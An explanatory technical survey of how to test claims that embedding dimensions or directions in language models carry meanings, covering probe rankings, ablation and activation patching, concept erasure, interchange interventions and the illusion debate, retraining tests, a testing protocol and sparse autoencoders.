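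Dalvi and colleagues had already noticed that a probe's ranking of dimensions need not match what the model relies on. In their English part-of-speech probe, keeping only the top 10% of dimensions gave 69.8% accuracy, compared with 15.8% for the bottom 10%, so the ranking was informative about the probe. They also ranked the dimensions of their translation models without grammatical labels, by how strongly each one correlated with a dimension in a separately trained model. Setting the top 50 dimensions in this ranking to zero lowered the translation score (BLEU) by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing dimensions in the order given by the grammar probes lowered the score less.

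### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers usually tested such a ranking by training a probe on the top k dimensions and measuring its accuracy. The first pitfall Antverg and Belinkov identify is that this accuracy depends on both the probe and the ranking. To separate the two effects, they tested the Linear and Gaussian probes with seven rankings each: the three described above, their reversed versions and a random one. They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 properties and layers 2, 7 and 12.

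In almost half of the configurations, every ranking did better than random and every reversed ranking did worse, as expected. In some of the others, once there were enough dimensions, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the Linear probe was with its own ranking. In other configurations, the Linear probe beat the Gaussian probe in the same way. Someone who tested each probe only with its own ranking would have attributed the winner's higher accuracy to a better ranking, when the difference came from the probe.

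The Gaussian probe's advantage came partly from memorizing which words have which label. In control tasks with random labels, it was less selective than the Linear probe once it had enough dimensions. Its failures occurred because some dimensions don't follow a normal distribution. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) confirmed this weakness. Adding a dimension can't reduce the information available about a label, but the Gaussian probe's estimate sometimes fell when it received another dimension, so the probe must have become worse.

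A fair comparison of rankings uses the same probe for all of them. Antverg and Belinkov found that for small sets of dimensions, even the Linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, though the Linear ranking was better for larger sets. The Probeless ranking usually came third. Judged by probe performance, the Gaussian ranking was therefore the best for naming a few top dimensions.

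### The best ranking for a probe was not the best for the model

The second pitfall is that none of these tests involves the model's output. Antverg and Belinkov therefore changed the top k dimensions inside multilingual BERT for English, Spanish and French, and let the remaining layers predict the word. They counted a change as intended if the model predicted a different form of the same word, such as "made" instead of "makes" when they had targeted tense. Predicting "prepared" would count as an error but not as an intended change.

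To turn a word with label z into one with label z′, they shifted each selected dimension in the direction of the new label's average:

new h_j = h_j + α_j (q_j(z′) − q_j(z)).

The coefficient α_j was 8 for the highest-ranked dimension and fell to 0 for the lowest. If the averages for feminine and masculine words on the top dimension are 0.2 and 0.5, the shift adds 8 × 0.3 = 2.4.

The result of testing dimensions by changing their values depends heavily on the new values. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 dimensions of the Probeless ranking made 49% of the model's predictions wrong and changed 37% of all predictions as intended. Setting the same 50 dimensions to zero made only 1% wrong and changed none as intended. Someone who only tried zeroing would have concluded that the model didn't use these dimensions. In most configurations, the researchers could zero 200 to 400 of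 the 768 dimensions without affecting the output.

The table gives the share of intended changes at the point where shifting more dimensions stopped helping, with the number of shifted dimensions in brackets.

| Property and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
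| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, layer 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |

Probeless had the highest share of intended changes in 19 of the 24 configurations in this test. The Gaussian ranking, which had been best for probing with few dimensions, did worse than the Linear ranking in 20 of the 24. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information embeddings encode and the information the network uses overlap but are not the same. The top 100 dimensions of the rankings also always overlapped more than chance would predict.

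The test favours Probeless, so its success is weaker evidence than it seems. The size of each shift is α_j times the difference between two averages. Probeless puts the dimensions with the largest differences first, so it changes the vector more than the other rankings do for the same number of dimensions. A fairer test would scale the shifts so that all three rankings move the vector by the same distance. The test doesn't inherently favour the Linear ranking in this way, so this bias doesn't explain its advantage over the Gaussian one, although the sizes of their shifts could also differ.

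The results also vary between models. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Probeless led in 11 of the 24 configurations and Linear in 8, and they tied in the other 5. For English tense in layer 7, the Linear ranking produced 34% intended changes and the Probeless ranking 9%. In models trained on a single language, Probeless again led in most cases.

The experiments also tested the model only on reproducing words it could already see. Dimensions that matter for this task may not matter when the model has to work out a missing word from its context. Because the researchers shifted dozens of dimensions at once, their results support claims about groups of dimensions, not about dimension 17 alone.

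### Rankings in current language models

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, repeated the comparison in five recent models from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The models read a record with a website's name and IP address (its numerical address on the internet) and had to copy one of them. The researchers first found the attention heads that mattered for this task, then ranked the single dimensions of those heads' outputs in two ways. One score was the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer when they set a dimension to zero. The other was information gain,

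H(Y) − Σ_b P(b) H(Y | b),

where H is entropy, Y tells whether the prompt was a copying task or an unrelated question, and b is one of eight ranges of the dimension's value. This score measures how much knowing the value reduces uncertainty about the type of prompt, and computing it doesn't involve changing the model.

The two rankings had the same top dimension in only one of the five models. In three others, their top dimensions were different but belonged to the same head, though in one of these there was only one head to choose from. The rankings could still be related. Copying a record and answering an arithmetic question are very different tasks, so many dimensions may distinguish them almost perfectly, and small differences would then decide which one ranks first. Comparing the top ten dimensions would have been more informative.

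Conversely, a dimension can matter to the model without helping a probe much. In Qwen3-8B, a detector that used the whole head separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, with an AUC of 1 (0.5 is guessing). A detector that used only the dimension whose removal did the most damage scored 0.665, about the same as randomly chosen dimensions from that head (0.633 on average).

Kadir and colleagues then tested the detectors on internet records from another source. The whole-head detectors still had an AUC of at least 0.971 in every model. The single-dimension detectors fell below 0.5 in three of the five models, including one detector that had scored 1 on the original data. So a dimension that passes an intervention test may still be a poor indicator of the concept in new data.

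Some recent methods require both kinds of evidence. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) looks for internal features that make a language model favour Hindi or Spanish. A feature must respond selectively to the language, and increasing it slightly must make words in that language more likely. The paper includes the second requirement because "selectivity is correlational".

Single units can pass a demanding test of this kind. Arora and colleagues studied questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answer, chose the top one in a group related to capitals, and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. In most examples, this could change the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas). The unit was an MLP neuron, whose axis the architecture singles out, unlike the axis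 of a sentence embedding dimension. The ranking also used the model's own answers instead of labels people had given the text.

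## How do interventions measure what a network relies on?

An analyst measures how much a network relies on a dimension by changing the dimension's value and recording what happens to the output. For a sentence embedding, the output comes from whatever system takes the embedding as input, such as a search engine or a classification layer.

### When the embedding is the final output

Cosine similarity splits exactly into one term per dimension:

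cos(x, y) = x₁y₁/(|x||y|) + x₂y₂/(|x||y|) + … + xₙyₙ/(|x||y|).

Suppose a query has the embedding (2, 1, 2), document A has (2, 2, 1) and document B has (2, −1, 2). All three vectors have length 3, so each term is a product divided by 9.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and A | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Query and B | 0.44 | −0.11 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
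| Difference | 0 | 0.33 | −0.22 | 0.11 |

Dimension 1 contributes about half of both similarities but doesn't affect which document comes first, while dimension 2 contributes less and determines the order. If the analyst sets dimension 2 to zero in all three embeddings and recomputes the cosines, A gets 0.95 and B gets 1.00, so B moves to the top. Setting dimension 1 to zero instead leaves A ahead, by 0.80 to 0.60. A search engine's users see only the order, so the analyst should judge a dimension by how often setting it to zero changes the top results rather than by the size of its terms.

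A single dimension can dominate these sums. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) compared the similarities of word vectors before and after removing one outlier dimension. In layer 12 of the language model XLNet and layer 11 of BERT, the similarities computed without that dimension explained only 2.8% and 4.6% of the variation in the original ones. Older word embeddings and the models' early layers had no such dimension.

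The terms also depend on the axes, since rotating the embeddings changes them but not their sum. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, therefore choose new axes with independent component analysis before interpreting each product as shared meaning between the two texts.

For a linear classification layer, replacing the value xⱼ with c changes the score by wⱼ(c − xⱼ), where wⱼ is the weight. Suppose a dimension has a weight of 1 and a mean of 5, and always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. Setting it to zero lowers every score by about 5 and may change many of the classifier's answers, while setting it to its mean changes scores by at most 0.1. Zeroing has a large effect because it removes a nearly constant amount from every score, even though the classifier gets almost no information about the sentence from this dimension.

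### Replacing part of a vector inside a network

When the vector lies inside a network, the analyst runs an input up to the chosen layer to get a vector h. They replace the values in the selected dimensions to get h′, then run the remaining layers on h′. If m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the correct answer, the effect is m(h) − m(h′). Researchers call this activation patching when the new values come from another input.

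The choice of new values affects what the test can show:

| Replacement | What must be true for a fair test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero means "no information" in this dimension | The dimension may never be near zero |
| The mean | The average is a neutral value | If values form two clusters, no real example may lie near the average |
| The value from a random input | The dimension can vary independently of the others | The inputs differ in many ways besides the concept |
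| The value from a matched counterfactual | The two inputs differ only in the concept | Someone has to construct the pairs |

Different interventions on the same dimensions can give very different results. In multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov found that zeroing some dimensions had almost no effect, but shifting them changed many of the model's answers.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, compares replacement values on several tasks, such as completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The researchers used each method to score the connections in a model, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the rest. They then measured how far the reduced model's preference for the right answer was from the full model's. They averaged this difference over reduced models of many sizes, and the best score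 is 0.

For GPT-2 Small, the gap was 0.03 when Mueller and colleagues scored the connections with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means, and 0.30 with constants tuned to do as little damage as possible. Random scores gave 0.75. For Qwen-2.5, the choice of replacement hardly mattered (0.15, 0.18 and 0.16). They acknowledge that the comparison favours counterfactual values because the final evaluation also used them.

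They also point out that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the experiment shows how the model ranks Mary above a random name, which may involve different components from ranking Mary above John. An analyst studying "emotionality" must similarly choose whether to compare an emotional sentence with a neutral, sad or angry one.

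### Vectors the network never produces

A vector can be unrealistic even if every value in it comes from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of a class whose vectors fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centred on zero, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. According to their proof, enough swaps of this kind will produce unnatural vectors for any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

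Such a vector can activate parts of the network that real inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units that assigns a vector to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. The third unit outputs

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

Vectors in class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those in class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit outputs 0 for all four vectors. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network assigns this new vector to class A, as the analyst hoped, but only because the third unit outputs 0.5. The other two units, whose outputs lead the network to assign real A vectors to class A, both output 0.

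All three common methods that Grant and colleagues tested on real models produced unnatural vectors. They don't consider this harmful in every case, since later layers ignore changes in some directions. Large changes deserve more suspicion, such as Antverg and Belinkov's shifts or some later experiments that multiplied activations by up to 15. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered vectors are from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

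### Effects that are too small or too large

When dimensions are redundant, ablating them one at a time can completely miss a network's reliance on them. Suppose a filter uses only dimensions 17 and 40, flagging a sentence as emotional if e₁₇ + e₄₀ is above zero, and both dimensions are 1 for emotional sentences and −1 for neutral ones. Setting either dimension to zero leaves a sum of 1 or −1, so no answer changes and the filter appears to use neither. Setting both to zero stops the filter from flagging anything.

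One method in MIB measures the effect of each connection exactly, but one connection at a time. On the sentences about Mary and John, it had the smallest gap of any method for GPT-2 Small (0.02). Surprisingly, its gap for Qwen-2.5 was 0.49, while an approximation that needs less computation reached 0.01. Mueller and colleagues mention two possible reasons. The exact method ignores joint effects, and its computational demands limited them to fewer examples.

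Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components, which are normally inactive on a task but take over when another component is ablated. The output may then stay the same even though the network normally uses the ablated part. Analysts can check for this by holding the later components at their values from the original run, so they cannot respond to the change.

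An intervention can also have a large effect for reasons unrelated to the concept. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant. The accuracy of a trained image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images looking unfamiliar rather than from missing information. Ablating ten dimensions of an embedding can lower accuracy in the same way, so the analyst has to compare the effect with that of ablating ten other dimensions.

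### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues used retraining to test importance scores, in a method called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They score the pixels of every image for a trained network, replace the highest-scoring fraction in both the training and the test images, and train a new network from scratch. They do this five times for each scoring method and fraction. The lower the new networks' accuracy, the better the scores. By this standard, several popular methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than random scores.

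Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the network, but the scores describe the original network, not the retrained one being tested. As with retrained surrogates, the result shows whether a dimension is replaceable. If the original network uses one of two identical dimensions, the retrained network can use the other without losing accuracy, and a perfect explanation of the original appears uninformative. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed, so they test removing several different fractions of the input.

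The opposite error is also possible. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that scores can do better on the test after losing all information about the network. For example, suppose the label always equals dimension 1, while dimension 2 is a coin flip. One network uses dimension 1, and another, badly trained, uses dimension 2. An accurate explanation ranks first the dimension each network uses. Removing that dimension and retraining gives 50% accuracy for the first network and 100% for the second, an average of 75%. A ranking that always puts dimension 1 first lowers accuracy to 50% for both networks, so it does better on the test, which rewards larger drops in accuracy.

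Song and colleagues found the same problem with real images. They blurred the maps of pixel scores or expanded their bright areas. Neither change can add information about the network, yet the altered maps did better in 150 of 162 comparisons. Scores for embedding dimensions can't be blurred this way because the dimensions have no spatial neighbours, but the two-dimensional example applies to them directly. ROAR mainly measures how much information about the label remains in the data after features are removed. This makes it useful for deciding which dimensions to store, but it's weak evidence about what a particular classifier relies on.

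### Erasing a concept

A concept can lie along a direction that mixes many dimensions, and ablating a few of them would then leave most of it intact. Concept erasure removes directions instead. In amnesic probing, the analyst trains a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, and removes the direction it uses. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

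x′ = x − (w·x)w.

The analyst trains another probe on what is left of the vectors, removes its direction too, and continues until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. The rest of the network then runs on the altered vectors. As a control, the analyst removes the same number of random directions from the original vectors.

Elazar and colleagues introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and applied it to BERT's word predictions. Their main result was that high probing accuracy for a property doesn't mean the model uses that property to predict words.

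LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, erases a concept in one step. It relies on a proof that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when all label groups have the same average vector. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. Belrose and colleagues used it to measure how much language models rely on part of speech and to reduce gender bias in BERT embeddings. Neither method is guaranteed to remove non-linear information. For example, if a dimension is 1 or −1 equally often for emotional sentences and always 0 for neutral ones, both groups average zero, but a decision tree can still separate them with two splits.

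### When erasing the answer changes nothing

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested amnesic probing on a task where they knew which information mattered. The models had to decide whether a sentence implies the same sentence with one noun phrase replaced. For example, "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I didn't see a dog" doesn't imply "I didn't see an animal". The answer depends on exactly two features: the relation between the noun phrases and whether the context reverses the direction of the inference, as negation does here.

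Rozanova and colleagues erased these features from the vector that enters the classification layer of five BERT and RoBERTa models. In one RoBERTa model with an accuracy of 79.8%, erasing the noun relation changed accuracy by +0.06 points, erasing the context by −0.09, and erasing both by +0.32. Erasing the correct answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.57 points, so the small changes from the other erasures are weak evidence that the model used neither feature. Only one of the five models lost much accuracy when the correct answer was erased (16.5 points).

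They suspect that erasure removes too few directions from a highly redundant vector. After they erased the answer, a linear probe's accuracy on it fell from 78.1% to 40.6%, but the model was right 78.2% of the time. They describe the classification layer as linear, but a linear layer with that accuracy would itself be a successful linear probe. So either the probes missed information or the layer isn't linear. The second explanation is plausible because RoBERTa's standard classification head applies a tanh function before its final linear step.

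Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse, which they call mnestic probing, by keeping only the directions the probes had found. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the noun relation, for both features combined, or for the answer. When they added directions for the context alone, accuracy rose barely faster than with random directions.

Their random controls matter most for testing a ranking. With as few as three random directions, a model sometimes matched its full performance and sometimes did far worse. This is possibly because training on the task had made the answer dominate the vector, as it seems to have done in Fukuhata and Kano's experiments. Suppose the vector is roughly su, where u is a fixed direction and the sign of s gives the answer. Projecting the vector onto three random directions shrinks its component along u but never reverses the sign. Whether the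 classifier still gets the right answer then depends on its intercept and on the other information in the vector, which would explain why the results varied so much.

An analyst who compares ten top-ranked dimensions with one random set may therefore get almost any result, which is another reason to use many random sets.

### Swapping a concept between inputs

An interchange intervention gives a concept the value it has in another input, instead of deleting the concept. To predict the output after the swap, the analyst needs a hypothesis about the steps of the computation. In an example from MIB, a language model adds 17 and 25. If the model carries a one as people do, replacing the carry with its value in 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the model gives the predicted output.

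The analyst also has to find the part of the vector that holds the carry. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal vectors often lack "interpretable dimensions in a standard basis", so researchers usually swap along learned directions. For one direction v of length 1, the altered vector is

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

In the example of the rotated embedding, emotional sentences are at (0, 1.41) or (1.41, 0), neutral ones are at (−1.41, 0) or (0, −1.41), and emotionality lies along (0.71, 0.71). Swapping in a neutral sentence's component along this direction moves the emotional sentence at (0, 1.41) to (−1.41, 0), where some neutral sentences are. Swapping in only dimension 1 from the neutral sentence at (−1.41, 0) instead gives (−1.41, 1.41). No sentence has this embedding, and it lies on the boundary between the two labels.

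Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions by adjusting v, with the network's weights unchanged, until swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the original DAS result from 2023. A simple network had learned to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. Using DAS, the researchers found that the network did this exactly as a person might, by first comparing the objects within each pair, but that this comparison appeared only along directions that combined several neurons.

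*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a public comparison based on MIB. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent and averaged over layers, for three concepts: the continent of a city, the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, and the carry in addition.

| What the analyst swaps | Continent | Answer position | Carry |
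|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 53 | 46 | 35 |
| Selected principal components | 62 | 53 | 37 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 58 | 38 |
| Selected dimensions | 68 | 66 | 47 |
| Directions learned by DAS | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| DAS with an added tanh | 84 | – | 53 |
| DAS with an added small network | 83 | 81 | – |

The selection method chose a set of dimensions by how well swapping them worked in the language model, rather than by how well they predicted human labels. The selected dimensions did better than principal components and sparse autoencoder features, which analysts often prefer because they seem easier to interpret. This gives some support for working with dimensions, but not for naming them one by one.

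Arad and colleagues warn that the more flexible methods in the last two rows might find concepts that the model doesn't contain, just as a powerful probe can memorize labels. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the test checks only the final answer, not the hypothesized steps that lead to it. Two hypotheses that predict the same answers after every swap therefore get the same score, so even a perfect score can't show which is right. The paper also notes that testing such claims at scale still requires a dataset of counterfactuals.

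### Success through an inactive pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can produce the predicted output without using the network's normal pathway. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third unit transmits the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden vector is (1, 0, 1), and the analyst swaps along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from an input of 5, whose vector is (5, 0, 5). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, even though the direction doesn't include the third unit. The swap uses the information in the first unit to activate the second.

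They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences about Mary and John. With DAS, they learned one direction in the residual stream and another among the 3,072 neurons of the MLP in layer 8. Earlier work had found this MLP unimportant for the task. Its output has 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on it. They removed the part of the MLP direction that had no effect on the output and tested the rest. For the residual stream direction, they removed the part that the most important later attention heads do not use.

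| What they swapped | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

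A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The residual stream direction works with or without the ignored part. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the ignored part is removed, and swapping the entire MLP activation has no useful effect. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an illusion. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and checking the result with more than the final output.

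In their reply, Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They show that the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues had treated as the obviously correct answer, also fails the test. Part of the direction (0, 0, 1) has no effect on the output, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping from 5 into 1 along this remaining part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues regard the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find anything in the MLP. They also criticize a second experiment, on factual knowledge, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

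Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't decide the matter alone. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the small network's hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the meaningful one. The objection about the 4.2% is weaker, because several components often share a task, and one that removes almost half of the preference would matter even if it rarely changed the answer alone. Most troubling, Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a successful swap there is little evidence that the MLP had learned anything relevant. The two groups agree on the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues also found a direction that changed about 70% of the answers.

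### A protocol for testing a ranking

Suppose someone claims that a content filter relies on ten top-ranked dimensions of an embedding to detect emotion. These steps would test the claim:

1. **Choose the output.** For the filter, record its answer and its score. For a search engine, record the order of the results.
2. **Divide the data.** Use one part to rank the dimensions and choose the size of the group, and keep the other for the final test. Put sentences from the same template or document in the same part, and add a second dataset from another source if possible.
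3. **Form groups.** Cluster dimensions that are correlated with each other, and add the close copies of the top ten as a second group to test.
4. **Swap the group.** Write pairs of sentences that differ in emotion but are otherwise as similar as possible. Replace the ten values in one sentence with those from its partner, and count how often the filter's answer changes as predicted. Repeat this with the mean as the replacement.
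5. **Compare with random sets.** Do the same with at least 199 random sets of ten dimensions. Match them to the top ten by variance, and scale the changes so that every set moves the vector equally far. If none of 199 sets does as well as the top ten, p is 1/200, or 0.005.
6. **Measure specificity.** Repeat the swaps with pairs that differ in topic but not in emotion. These swaps should rarely change the filter's answer.
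7. **Reverse the test.** Keep the ten dimensions and swap all the others. If the filter relies mainly on the ten, most of its answers should stay the same.
8. **Check the altered vectors.** Measure how far they are from the nearest real embeddings. If the effect comes only from the most distant ones, it is weak evidence about normal inputs.

If the vector lies inside a network, the analyst should also repeat step 4 with the later components held at their original values.

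The claim that the filter relies on the top ten dimensions fails if swapping them changes its answers no more often than swapping the matched random sets, provided the test was large enough to detect a difference. A change rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points with 400 pairs, but 3.2 with 45, the size of Schetnikov's test set. If only the larger group from step 3 changes the answers more often than its own random sets do, the evidence supports reliance on that cluster but not on the ten dimensions in particular.

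If swaps between topics change the answers as often as swaps between emotions, the filter relies on the ten dimensions, but the claim that they carry emotion fails. If the effect disappears in the second dataset, the claim holds only for sentences like those in the first.

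## What can carry a semantic label better than a single dimension?

An analyst can run these tests on any part of an embedding that they can measure and change, so they don't have to start with single dimensions. They can learn a direction from labelled examples, compute a new set of axes, choose an encoder whose dimensions have meanings by design, or train a sparse autoencoder to find features. Researchers at Anthropic also translate whole internal vectors into text.

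### Directions learned from examples

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to subtract one group's average embedding from another's. If μ_E is the average for emotional sentences and μ_N the average for neutral ones, the direction is

v = μ_E − μ_N,

and a new sentence with embedding x gets the score v·x. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions that both depend on topic as well as emotion:

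| Topic | Emotional sentence | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | (−3, −5) | (−5, −3) |
| Travel | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Money | (5, 3) | (3, 5) |

On either dimension alone, the best threshold classifies only four of the six sentences correctly, because topic changes the values more than emotion does. The average is (1, −1) for the emotional sentences and (−1, 1) for the neutral ones, so the difference is v = (2, −2). Every emotional sentence scores 4 and every neutral one scores −4, because the effect of topic cancels out.

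A linear probe learns the weights that best separate the groups, which can give a different direction from the difference between the averages. Suppose emotion affects only dimension 1, so the second coordinates in the table become −4, 0 and 4 for both groups. The difference between the averages is now (2, 0), which is dimension 1 alone and again gets four sentences right. A probe can learn the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for every emotional sentence and −1 for every neutral one. Dimension 2 has the same values for emotional and neutral sentences, but its weight is as large as dimension 1's because it is used to subtract the topic. The label "emotionality" therefore describes the probe's direction, not dimension 2.

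A concept activation vector is a probe direction v in the space of a network's internal vectors h. To find it, the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from random examples, then scales the classifier's weights to length 1. The sensitivity ∇f(h)·v measures how quickly the network's output f changes as h moves along v, where ∇f(h) lists the slope of f along each dimension. For example, slopes of 3 and 1 and v = (0.71, −0.71) give a sensitivity of about 1.4. This is evidence about the network's behaviour, though only for very small changes in h. About half of all random directions also have a positive sensitivity, so the analyst needs to compare v's sensitivity with that of directions learned from two random groups of examples.

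Learned directions did better than selected dimensions for all three concepts in the interchange tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their main weakness is that they depend on the labelled examples. If the emotional sentences contain more exclamation marks than the neutral ones, the direction may track punctuation instead of emotion. The method also finds only concepts that someone has labelled.

### New axes without labels

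Other methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), compute axes from the embeddings alone. Varimax rotates the leading principal components so that each depends mainly on a few of the original dimensions. This makes the components easier to describe, but it helps only if those dimensions already have meanings.

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions along which the values are least normally distributed. In the rotated embedding from earlier, emotional sentences are at (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), and neutral ones are at (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). The variance is 1 in every direction, so PCA doesn't single out any axis. Along either coordinate axis, the values are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, with a kurtosis of 2. Along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), they are 1, 1, −1 and −1, with a kurtosis of 1, which is further from the normal distribution's 3. ICA therefore selects the diagonals,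 one of which is the emotion direction.

Independent component analysis (ICA) doesn't show which component represents emotion, or which end of that component means "emotional". It also assumes that the concepts vary independently and that there are no more concepts than dimensions. Neither assumption is safe for text, where anger, exclamation marks and short sentences often occur together.

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) tested whether new axes are more specific than the 64 dimensions of AlphaEarth, some of which other researchers had named. They sorted the classes of 14 published maps into 20 concept groups, such as water, cropland and ridges. They counted an axis as aligned with a class if its value alone distinguished pixels of that class from other pixels with an AUROC of at least 0.65, whether high or low values marked the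 class. An axis aligned with any class in a group counted as aligned with the group.

The median AlphaEarth dimension aligned with 12 of the 20 groups, and the median principal component with 9. For Tessera, a satellite embedding with 128 dimensions, the medians were 9 and 4. PCA makes the axes more specific, but most still align with several groups. Part of this overlap comes from geography. For example, peat soils often lie under wetlands, so even a perfect wetland axis could align with more than one group.

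### Embeddings with built-in meanings

An encoder can also produce dimensions with meanings set from the start, such as answers to yes/no questions. Opitz and colleagues describe a method by Benara and colleagues in which a language model answers the questions. The resulting embeddings predicted brain responses to language better than several baselines. People can check such a dimension by answering the same question themselves. The recorded answers may still be wrong, especially if they come from a smaller model trained to imitate the original answers.

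It is hard to find questions that suit every kind of text. According to Opitz and colleagues, question-based embeddings don't yet seem to perform as well as ordinary ones, and researchers have compared them mainly with simple baselines such as word counts.

Another approach assigns a block of dimensions to each aspect of meaning. For S3BERT, Opitz and Frank trained an encoder so that the similarity between two texts' blocks for an aspect, such as negation or quantity, matches a separate measure of that aspect. "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have an overall similarity of 0.76. Their shared concepts raise the score, and the different numbers of men lower it. However, only the similarity between blocks has a meaning, so the single dimensions inside a block remain as hard to interpret as before.

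Sparse search models such as SPLADE use words as dimensions. SPLADE gives each text a weight, usually zero, for each of 30,522 words and word fragments. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) compares several search methods by the position of the first relevant result. For each query, a method scores 1 divided by that position, or 0 if the result is not in the top ten. SPLADE averaged 0.340, above a standard keyword method (0.183) but below the ordinary dense encoder SimLM (0.411). Words are also imperfect labels, since "bank" can refer to a river or to finance.

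### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an existing embedding as a few active features from a much larger learned set. It consists of an encoder and a decoder with a selection rule S between them:

z = S(W_enc e + b_enc),  ê = W_dec z + b.

The SAE's encoder (a separate network from the one that produced the embedding e) computes one number for each feature, and S sets most of these numbers to zero. The rest are the activations z. The decoder has one fixed direction per feature, multiplies each direction by that feature's activation, and adds the results to get the reconstruction ê. Training minimizes the squared distance between e and ê. The SAE has more features than the embedding has dimensions because its design is based on the assumption of superposition.

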